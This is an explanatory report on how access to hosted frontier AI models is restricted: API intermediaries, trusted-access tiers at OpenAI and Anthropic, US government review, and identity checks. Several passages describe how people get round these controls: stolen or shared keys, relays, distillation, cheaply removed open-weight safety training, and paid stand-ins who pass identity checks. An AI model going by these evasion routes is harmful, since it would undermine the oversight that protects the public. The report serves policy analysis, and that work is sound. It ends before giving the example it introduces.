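# Controlling remote access to frontier AI models: technical and organisational barriers

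## How people reach a frontier model and where access can be restricted

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Developers usually host these models on their own servers or a partner's, and people use them over a network. Some people type into a website or an app, while others write programs that send requests through an API, an interface that lets programs use the model remotely. Either way, users receive only the model's answers. The weights, the numbers that training produced and that make the model work, stay on the server.

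This arrangement lets the developer decline to answer any request. Controlling remote access means using that power to decide which people and organisations may use a model. Developers have several reasons to do this. Some models have abilities, such as finding security flaws in other people's software, that would be dangerous if misused. Competitors may want to copy the model, and laws may limit which countries a company can serve.

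### The path of a request

When a claims handler at an insurance company asks the firm's in-house assistant to summarise a medical report, the employer is the first party that can refuse access, because the handler logs in with a company account. The employer can block some departments from using the assistant, and it can close the handler's account on the day the handler leaves the company.

The assistant then sends the request outside the company with an API key, a secret string that identifies an account to the API. Anyone who holds the key can use the account. This key belongs to the insurer, so nobody outside the company can tell which employee is asking unless the insurer passes on another identifier.

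In this example the insurer buys its access from an aggregator, a company such as OpenRouter that offers many developers' models through one account and one bill. A reseller, which sells access to a model under its own contract, would take the same place in the chain. The aggregator looks up the insurer's key and checks that the account has credit and may use the requested model. It can refuse the request at this point. Otherwise it forwards the request under its own key, so the request now carries the aggregator's name instead of the insurer's.

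People can also reach a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, which rents out computing power and offers models from several developers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the controls that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI document for their services. Both cloud platforms can restrict access to a model by account and by the caller's role within that account. Google adds a separate consent step for certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

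The last party is the developer, which supplies the model and sets the terms on which the other parties may offer it. The developer can limit the number of requests, filter them, or cut off a customer, though how much traffic it sees depends on its arrangement with the cloud platform. The model's response then returns through the same parties, and each has another chance to block it. Some of these checks overlap. For example, Google screens images sent to the Anthropic models on its platform for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filtering.

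Many requests take a shorter route. Someone using the developer's own website, for example, deals only with the developer. The long route matters because each intermediary can refuse a request but also hides the people behind it. When the claims handler's question reaches the model, it may carry only the aggregator's name. Relays, which are unauthorised servers that forward many customers' requests through accounts they control, depend on hiding their customers in the same way.

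### Authentication, authorisation, logging and revocation

A hotel keycard illustrates what happens at each of these checkpoints. When a guest holds the card to a door, the lock identifies whose card it is (authentication). It then checks what that guest may use, so the card opens room 412 and the gym but not room 413 (authorisation). The hotel's system records each opening (logging), and the front desk cancels the card when the guest checks out or loses it (revocation).

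The comparison also shows the weakness of API keys. The lock checks the card but not who is holding it, so a guest can lend the card to a friend and a thief can use it until someone notices. An API key can be shared or stolen in the same way. The front desk may have checked a passport before issuing the card, but that was a separate check, made only once. Ansari makes the same distinction for the big providers, which authenticate accounts and trace requests to them. This falls short of the full "know-your-customer" duty that banks have to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it poses.

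A provider can authorise a whole organisation, one project inside it, or a single key to use a hosted model. OpenAI also lets enterprise customers list the network addresses from which their accounts will accept requests. Authorisation also includes quotas. According to Ansari's survey, in May 2026 Anthropic allowed 50 requests a minute on its lowest paid tier and 4,000 on its highest numbered one, while OpenAI raised an account's limits as its total payments passed thresholds running from $5 to $1,000. Limits like these protect capacity and slow down abuse, but a payment history is weak evidence of a customer's identity.

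Providers keep logs for a limited time. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to exclude their content from the logs or retain nothing. Google's standard period is 90 days, with a 60-day scheme for designated advanced models. An investigator who learns of misuse after these periods may still find an account and a payment record, but probably not the conversation.

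Providers can revoke access in steps. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, allows it to slow an account down, suspend it or terminate it. These measures affect only future requests, since no provider can recall an answer that a user has already saved. Revocation is also only as precise as the authentication behind it. If the developer in the insurance example sees only the aggregator's key, it can either cut off the aggregator and all its customers or ask the aggregator to find the culprit.

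### Restricting the user and restricting the model

The controls described so far determine who may use a model. Safeguards are refusals and filters that limit what the model will do for a user who already has access. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses can train it to decline medical questions, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which gives this example, calls the training a "software-level" control and the vetting a "procedural" one.

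Developers combine safeguards on requests with checks on who gets access because each addresses a weakness in the other. A safeguard works on the text of a request, and a security engineer testing their own company's network may type exactly what an attacker would. No filter can separate two identical requests without information about the people who sent them. An access check can provide that information, but it gives the developer little indication of what an approved customer will do later. In an early case that Shevlane describes, Google's Vision service could recognise faces only from a fixed set of celebrities, and Google also limited which customers could use the feature.

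Once a developer knows who a customer is, it can relax the safeguards for that customer. Trusted access programmes apply this idea by giving approved users stronger models or fewer refusals.

### Structured access

Shevlane's paper named the idea that a developer could share a model without handing it over. At the time, researchers who worried about misuse mostly argued about which code, data and weights to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane objected that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does useful work. A hosted service separates the two, so that people can use the tool without holding the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that lets someone into certain rooms of a building.

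Shevlane argues that a tool of this sort has no safe part that could be published on its own. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. People who used only what was released had a chatbot that couldn't talk, while those who found replacement code online had the whole thing, offensive output included. Publishers also can't take information back if the danger turns out to be greater than expected, and recipients can pass it on to anyone.

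Structured access in Shevlane's sense requires controls on modification and reproduction as well as hosting, because a user who can alter or rebuild the model can bypass all the other rules. That means keeping the weights secret, defending the servers against theft, and watching for customers who collect answers in bulk to train their own model.

An obvious objection to controlling access this way is that it gives a few companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that handing everyone a copy of a technology doesn't give them any say over how others use it. The second point seems right, but the first depends on institutions that still have to be built. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) address the first point by separating how capable a system may become from who may obtain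 it, two questions that debates about release tend to conflate. They would have national AI safety institutes or a standards body, rather than developers, decide who may obtain a system.

### Whom a restriction is meant to stop

A barrier that works well against one kind of unwanted user can be nearly useless against another.

Casual misusers have ordinary accounts and won't spend much money or effort on misuse. Having to log in, provide a payment card and risk losing the account probably deters many of them, and safeguards catch many of the rest.

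Criminals will spend money and lie to gain access. They may apply under a false identity or use a key stolen from an honest customer. Authentication then succeeds, and the provider has to detect the misuse from the account's behaviour.

Companies that want to copy a model collect its answers in large numbers and use them to train their own, a practice called distillation. Each request may look harmless, such as a maths problem or a piece of code, so quotas and spotting patterns across requests matter more than filtering for dangerous content. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made much of their recent progress this way, though several of them dispute it.

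Insiders are employees and contractors who already have legitimate access. Stricter identity checks do little to prevent misuse by insiders, because they are who they claim to be. Giving each of them less access helps, as does keeping logs and having someone review them.

Ansari's survey gives a rough idea of how well the standard controls work. Ansari considered each control against twelve possible adversaries, covering four roles (developer, deployer, end user, and someone who modifies the model) at three levels of capability. Account identity and request tracing applied to six of the twelve, and Ansari rated it adequate against two, partly adequate against two, and inadequate against two. Access control by organisation, project or key did slightly better. It was adequate against three adversaries, partly adequate against two, and inadequate against one. Ansari rated no control adequate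 against a deployer with the resources of a state.

Any check on access can admit people who should be kept out (wrongful admission) or refuse people who should be let in (wrongful refusal). Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply for access to a model and ten of them mean harm. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly refuses only 2% of the honest applicants will refuse about 209 people, of whom 200 are honest. A stricter check may catch the tenth but will refuse more honest people, while a looser one will refuse fewer honest people but may admit more who mean harm. Only better information about the applicants reduces both errors at once. People who are wrongly refused can complain, but a wrongful admission may not be discovered until the damage is done, if ever.

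### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has the file can run it on their own machines, where there is no account to check or suspend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Safeguards don't reliably survive either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. AISI acknowledges that open weights also have advantages. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and no provider can change it or take it away.

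How much a restriction on a hosted model achieves depends partly on how far behind the best downloadable (open-weight) models are. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days. On a general capability index, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

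Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for January to May 2026 when it counted an open model as having caught up once the closed one was no longer significantly better. The average rose to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI suspects that even six months is too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. All these comparisons also leave out models that the leading laboratories have built but not released.

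For access control, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking may matter more than how far they lag in general ability. In July 2026 AISI measured the hacking lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag was 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. The tests differ, so the two results don't show that the gap has widened since July. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

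The biggest open-weight models need far more hardware than most people own, which slows their spread a little, but not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

Access control also affects the lag. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of tighter rules on chips and partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. If copying helps open-weight developers catch up, then keeping copiers out of hosted models also delays the release of comparable models that are free to download.

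## Deciding what to restrict and who qualifies

The developer of a hosted model can change the terms of access at any time. It can start with a few customers and admit more later, or open the model to everyone and hold back only the dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic do both, and since June 2026 the US government has had a say in whom they admit.

### From general release to no release

General release with safeguards gives the widest access to a hosted model. Anyone can sign up, and filters block the requests that worry the developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 this way on June 9, 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), it blocked some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology and routed the people who asked them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small hospital and a large bank get the same model without having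 to apply. This approach disadvantages people whose honest work looks like an attack. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that it still had false positives to reduce.

A trusted access programme that gives approved users fewer refusals deals with that problem directly. The developer can admit or remove a customer without changing the model. The programme depends on good vetting, because a criminal who gets through gains the abilities the filters were meant to withhold.

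A developer can also put the most sensitive abilities into a separate specialist model, as OpenAI does with its Cyber models. Ordinary accounts can't reach that model, so bypassing the public model's filters doesn't give access to it. But the developer has to maintain another model, and customers have to keep switching to newer versions. OpenAI has closed GPT-5.5-Cyber to new customers and will remove it from the API on February 1, 2027.

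A preview for named partners suits a model whose dangers nobody understands well yet. The developer knows every user and can end the preview if something goes wrong. A preview can also give defenders a head start, for example by letting the makers of widely used software search their own products for security flaws for 90 days before anyone else gets the model. However, the partners tend to be large companies, and everyone else has to wait for access.

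Some customers need only the results of a model's work, which a developer can provide without giving them general use of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how the company let business customers run its code scanner, Claude Security, on its most restricted model. They get a list of weaknesses in their own code and suggested patches. A developer could go further by running simulated attacks itself for customers who ask and giving them only a report, but those customers would have to let the developer into their most sensitive systems.

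Withholding the model prevents customers from misusing it, but leaves defenders unprepared if a rival builds something similar or a thief steals the weights. It makes most sense as a short delay while the developer prepares one of the other arrangements.

### Matching models to users

Differential access is the policy of giving defenders better AI tools than attackers can get. A developer that follows it assesses both the model and the people who want access, and restricts the model more tightly as its abilities grow.

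The UK's AISI rates hacking ability on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state), where 2 is an apprentice and 4 is an expert. A cautious developer goes by the model's best result, so a model that reaches level 2 in one area and level 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer can promote a model at the bottom of the scale to everybody. It admits users in tiers to a model in the middle, and refuses access by default to one at the top, with a few exceptions.

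Users differ in how securely they could handle a powerful model (their maturity) and in how many other people depend on them (their criticality). The maker of a popular phone operating system scores high on both. A water company is critical but may have hardly any security staff. An independent bug hunter may be highly skilled, but few people depend on them directly.

A model's ability is a fair starting point for judging risk, but the risk also depends on who benefits from that ability and what attackers can already get. Defenders and attackers can use the same skill to find flaws, and which of them gains more depends largely on how quickly people install fixes. Once an open-weight model reaches level 5, withholding a hosted model of the same level mostly penalises defenders. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a restriction that makes sense at launch may make little sense a year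 later.

Maturity and criticality often favour different applicants. The water company needs help more than the phone maker, but is less able to keep a dangerous tool safe. Developers can instead admit the security firms that protect such companies, so that one approval benefits hundreds of customers. In practice, this option is limited. OpenAI doesn't let approved users serve their own customers with its trusted access and refers them to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service and doesn't yet accept products that let a firm's customers give the model their own instructions.

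Maturity is also much easier to prove than importance to others, which is a matter of judgement. An applicant can show its maturity by submitting a security certificate or an audit report. A scheme that relies on documents will therefore tend to favour well-organised companies over vulnerable ones, even if its designers intended the opposite.

Independent researchers are numerous and hard to supervise, so a developer that has just built a much stronger model has reason to cut off their access first. OpenAI's current tiers come close to doing that.

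### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity tools, includes a trusted access programme with two levels of approval, Blue and Red, above the Standard level that everyone else has. OpenAI expects Standard users to use the tools for reviewing and patching code. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Red is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and for controlled research into vulnerabilities.

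| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, and earlier supported models such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
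| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI lets individuals apply for Blue approval but reserves Red for businesses, with a few exceptions. Blue approval makes no difference on the newest models. An independent researcher who has it meets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but faces the same safeguards as any member of the public on GPT-6.2 Astra.

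OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18. An employee can start a company's application, but only an administrator can submit it. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor is close to criticality, but OpenAI doesn't say how much it counts, so applicants can't predict the result.

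Red approval gives an organisation access to GPT-5.6 Cyber but not to GPT-6 Cyber. For the newer model, OpenAI must approve the organisation again and verify its security setup. OpenAI gives no explicit reason, but it probably approves organisations only for a particular level of model ability. If approvals carried over automatically, every organisation that had qualified for an older, weaker Cyber model would immediately get access to each new one. A second check lets OpenAI start with a smaller group.

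Approved users still start with the standard safeguards. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and the user must then turn it on for the request. A security engineer who is only writing a spreadsheet macro has no reason to turn it on. Some safeguards remain even at the Red level.

### Fable, Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable is for the public and has safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, while Mythos is for vetted security teams and life scientists.

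Anthropic's test results partly show how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a small loss for scientists that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. On CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic reports 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 but no score for Fable 5.2, so the two can't be compared on the test where the comparison would matter most.

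In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. It did this through Project Glasswing, a scheme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. Fortune (2026) cited a report that Anthropic had privately warned senior US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the scheme, but explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* why it still wouldn't offer the model to everyone. It said safeguards had to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and that as far as it knew, no developer had managed both. It planned to admit more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers next.

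Fable 5 followed on June 9. It seems to have avoided part of the difficulty by accepting less precise filters, since a defender whose legitimate question triggered one could still get an answer from a different model. On the same day, Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the version without some of those safeguards, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Mythos 5.1 was still "limited to vetted partners" in September.

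Access is now much wider. Security teams apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers that all include Mythos 5.2 but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards.

Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported weakness is real. Organisations and individuals can apply, there is no default limit on the number of users, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff carry out authorised attacks, and covers up to 75 users. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as those that run power grids or transfer money between banks. It covers up to 25 users and has no target decision time, because Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government. Running a power grid isn't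 enough to qualify, since Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most infrastructure operators. For current models, members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized tier without a new review.

An independent researcher with a paid plan can apply to use Mythos 5.2, whereas in April 2026 only chosen partners could use a Mythos model. Anthropic's policy is more generous to individuals than OpenAI's, but access to Mythos is now a weaker sign of what a user can do with it, because someone with Defense Access uses the same model as a team testing a power grid, with more of the filters on. Mythos 5.2 costs from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. By default, Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days to check for misuse.

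In October Anthropic said it might turn down an organisation whose main business is not defensive, whose identity it cannot confirm, or that operates where the law might let someone compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the abilities on or use them for something else.

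The programme softens the effect of a wrongful refusal. An organisation that applies for a high tier and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

### Who chooses the customers

A security firm with approved access can do more for its clients than an equally skilled firm without it, which is why Axios described the developers as kingmakers in cybersecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their own security products, so they may end up vetting competitors. An independent body could do the vetting in such cases.

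Toh and Jain compare three ways of deciding how tightly to restrict a model. Developers can decide for themselves under published rules, which is fast, but nobody independent checks the result. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carry more authority but are slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent body certifies each decision against published evidence. The US government has used none of the three, relying instead on an executive order, a voluntary framework that it hasn't published, and direct dealings with individual companies.

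President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Participation is voluntary. California Insider quotes a provision under which companies would give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* quotes another provision, under which companies can work with the government to choose those partners. Agencies would use a classified test to decide which models the order covers.

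On June 26, OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that roughly 20 customers were approved, none of whom OpenAI named. The same day, the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US organisations. Anthropic had taken the model offline two weeks earlier because of an order against its use by foreign nationals.

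The government was concerned that criminals could use models like these to find weaknesses in critical networks. OpenAI, however, considered GPT-5.6 Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and below the company's own risk threshold, though it acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks. It accepted the limited release but said that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

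Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. The press reported that the administration approved the customers. In its launch announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". The think tank finds it more telling that the administration then cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, as Axios reported on July 8. In the think tank's view, this made government approval of public releases a formal practice.

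The same disagreement returned ten days later. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration was now dictating who could use new models from both companies. The White House denied it. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. The article also described government approval of the Glasswing and Daybreak partners as a possible later step, not a rule already in force. The report and the denial may both be narrowly accurate, because a company that has just seen a rival's models go offline for weeks may not feel free to decline a voluntary request.

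### The dispute over "trusted partners"

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of the framework's rules for handling models safely. During the 30-day review, companies or agencies would limit which employees could use a model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who opened it. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. The rules for choosing partners remained unknown, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear even whether foreign governments could qualify.

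Fortune reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the rules in late July and sent in edits. Smaller laboratories complained that they couldn't see the rules, and Fortune described the covered models, the thresholds and the list of partners as unclear to much of the industry. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that this secrecy favours the companies that are already ahead. A small developer can't prepare for a review whose thresholds it doesn't know, while its biggest competitors have helped to draft them.

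Both parties' usual allies objected. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "unpredictable approach". More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework's publication in September (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they praised the administration's support for AI before asking it to develop the framework openly. Meanwhile, companies were competing for a place on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America".

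Some critics fear favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that appointees were deciding "company by company" without any law or oversight. Anthropic's experience makes this worry understandable. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and that Anthropic sued. But the same administration let Project Glasswing continue after lifting its restrictions, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported. None of this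 proves that politics decided who got access. Without published criteria, however, an excluded company can't tell whether it failed a security test or displeased officials.

Foreign safety testers can be left out too. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic didn't give AISI Mythos 5.1, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Withholding models from outside testers has a drawback. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that these testers need more access as models become more sophisticated, because they help developers find ways users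 could defeat the safeguards.

There are good reasons to keep the framework's tests and list of partners secret. Adversaries could learn from published tests what the reviewers look for and what they miss, and thieves would know from a public list of partners whose accounts are worth stealing. Neither reason applies to the conditions for becoming a partner. Anthropic tells applicants which certificates, registrations and test reports it accepts for each kind of organisation, and it can do so without revealing how its filters work or who has been approved. The government could publish a similar list of accepted evidence and still keep its tests classified.

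## Checking who an applicant is

A developer that wants to admit only certain customers must first find out who is applying. Most of the methods come from banking, where the know-your-customer (KYC) duty began as a way to prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes proposals to extend the duty to cloud companies, so that nobody could anonymously rent enough computing power to train a powerful model. Identity verification, one part of KYC, confirms that applicants are the people or organisations they claim to be, but not that they are trustworthy.

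*Digital Identity Guidelines*, the US government's standard for checking identity, by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, divides the process into three steps. Resolution establishes which person the applicant claims to be, validation tests whether the identity evidence is genuine, and verification tests whether it belongs to the applicant. A post office clerk handing over a registered parcel does all three in a few seconds by reading the name on a driving licence, checking the card for tampering, and comparing the photo with the customer's face. An online check has to do the same through a phone camera.

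### Checking a person

Anthropic introduced identity checks for some users of its Claude models in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026), no other major AI chatbot had them at the time. Persona, a San Francisco identity-verification company, carries out the checks.

The user first photographs an original physical identity document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives passports, driving licences and national identity cards as examples. Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots and scans, probably because a forger can alter an image file more easily than a plastic card. It also refuses identity cards stored on a phone.

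The user may then have to take a live selfie. Software checks for signs that a living person, rather than a photograph or recording, is in front of the camera (liveness detection). It also measures the face to create a facial geometry template, which it compares with the picture on the document.

The last step is screening. Persona's *Your identity matters. So does your privacy* explains that the company may compare an applicant's details with fraud signals and with sources such as public records. Persona then sends its client a result like "verified" or "not verified", with any supporting information the client has asked for. The client decides what to collect and whether a human reviews the case, so two developers using Persona can run quite different checks.

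Anthropic checks the identity of only some users. It may ask for identification when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. A company spokesperson described the check more narrowly in Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, saying it applied to a small number of cases in which activity looked fraudulent or abusive. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic described the check as a way to appeal for users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned.

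Whether OpenAI checks someone depends mostly on what they ask for. Individuals who apply for trusted access to its cybersecurity tools must pass a government ID check, also through Persona. OpenAI adds KYC checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Persona stores the documents and selfies of Claude users. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but doesn't keep its own copies of the images. Anthropic is still the "data controller", which means it decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps it, so a user who objects to either has to raise it with Anthropic.

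### Checking an organisation

OpenAI announced its organisation check in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that passing it unlocked advanced models and additional capabilities on OpenAI's developer platform. At first, the check mostly established one person's identity. A developer submitted a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could be used to verify one organisation every 90 days. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* speculated that OpenAI's reasons included protecting its models from copying and linking real names to dangerous requests that got past the safeguards.

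The current procedure, which OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets out, separates business verification from identity verification. Some products require one and some require both.

To start business verification, the applicant gives the organisation's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address, and a tax or registration number if OpenAI requests one. OpenAI may compare these with the official registers. A match shows that the organisation exists, but it doesn't show that the applicant is connected to it, because a company's registration details are public in many countries.

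The developer therefore also has to check the person applying. OpenAI may ask for evidence that the applicant has authority to act for the organisation. Anthropic at first checked only individuals, but by late August 2026 it had added a business check. It asks for the organisation's name, address and registration number, and the representative's photo ID.

OpenAI also asks what the organisation does or how it intends to use the models. An applicant can lie, but a written answer gives the developer something to compare with the account's later behaviour. For example, a small design studio that starts sending thousands of requests about industrial control systems will stand out. OpenAI may then run compliance and risk screening before it approves the application, declines it or asks for more information. A declined applicant keeps whatever access it already had.

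Banks also have to establish who owns a business customer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions owners in its list of what an organisation should have ready, though OpenAI's compliance screening may cover them. If it doesn't, a company that the developer would have refused could get access through a newly registered subsidiary with accurate papers and a blameless director.

### What a passed check proves

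When a person passes the checks, the developer has good evidence that the document is genuine, that its holder was in front of the camera, and that the screening found nothing alarming. For an organisation that passes, the developer knows that it exists and that a particular person applied on its behalf.

Checking an applicant's identity and record doesn't reveal their intent. Someone planning their first crime can have a real passport and a clean record. The checks also don't show who will use the account later, because the applicant can give the login to a colleague or sell it to a stranger.

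The check is still useful, mainly because it makes later punishments more effective. A banned user with an anonymous account can open another under a new email address. OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, so a banned user needs somebody else's identity to return. Forrester also expected the checks to deter hackers, who would know that their activity could be traced to a real name (*Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*).

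### Forged, borrowed and bought identities

People who can't or won't verify under their own names can fake an identity or get a real person to verify for them. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reported in November that sellers were offering both synthetic documents and stand-in account owners. Better document readers can catch more forgeries, but they don't help against stand-ins, whose documents and faces are real.

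Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* gives the fullest account of the trade in stand-ins. Anthropic offers Claude in Indonesia but not in China, and resellers were paying Indonesians to open and verify accounts for Chinese customers. One woman earned about a dollar for opening an account and never learned who would use it. A student who recruited about 20 people described jobs that paid about three dollars, split between recruiter and recruit. On November 8 an Indonesian publication counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks, with prices starting at about $10.

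In these cases the check may have worked as its designers intended. It confirmed that a real Indonesian was holding their own identity card, but it could not detect the arrangement behind the application, because no document or face would show it.

This trade is older than Claude's checks. Cheng traces it back at least seven years, through cryptocurrency exchanges that also verify their customers. In 2019 an investor in Beijing paid about $90 for someone else's identity documents, and by 2024 recruiters in Indonesia were offering less than two dollars for a completed exchange check. These prices suggest that organised recruitment has made stand-ins cheap, though they don't show a steady fall because they are for different things in different countries. One broker told Cheng that mostly the same people were now doing the work for Claude's checks.

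Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* describes a similar market in Russia, where intermediaries reportedly charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles and recruit foreign workers on building sites. The article's only source is a Telegram channel, so its details are much less certain than those from Indonesia.

A check that costs so little to defeat won't stop a business. One storefront that Cheng examined charged a one-time fee of $20 for verification, compared with $180 a month for the larger Claude subscription. The cost matters more if the developer keeps finding and closing the accounts, because the buyer must pay for a new stand-in each time. At least one seller offered no refund and warned that an account might be banned immediately after it passed verification. Cheng found no data on how long the rented accounts usually last.

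### How the errors add up

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the error rates of its checks, but a hypothetical example can show how adding a second check affects wrongful admissions and wrongful refusals.

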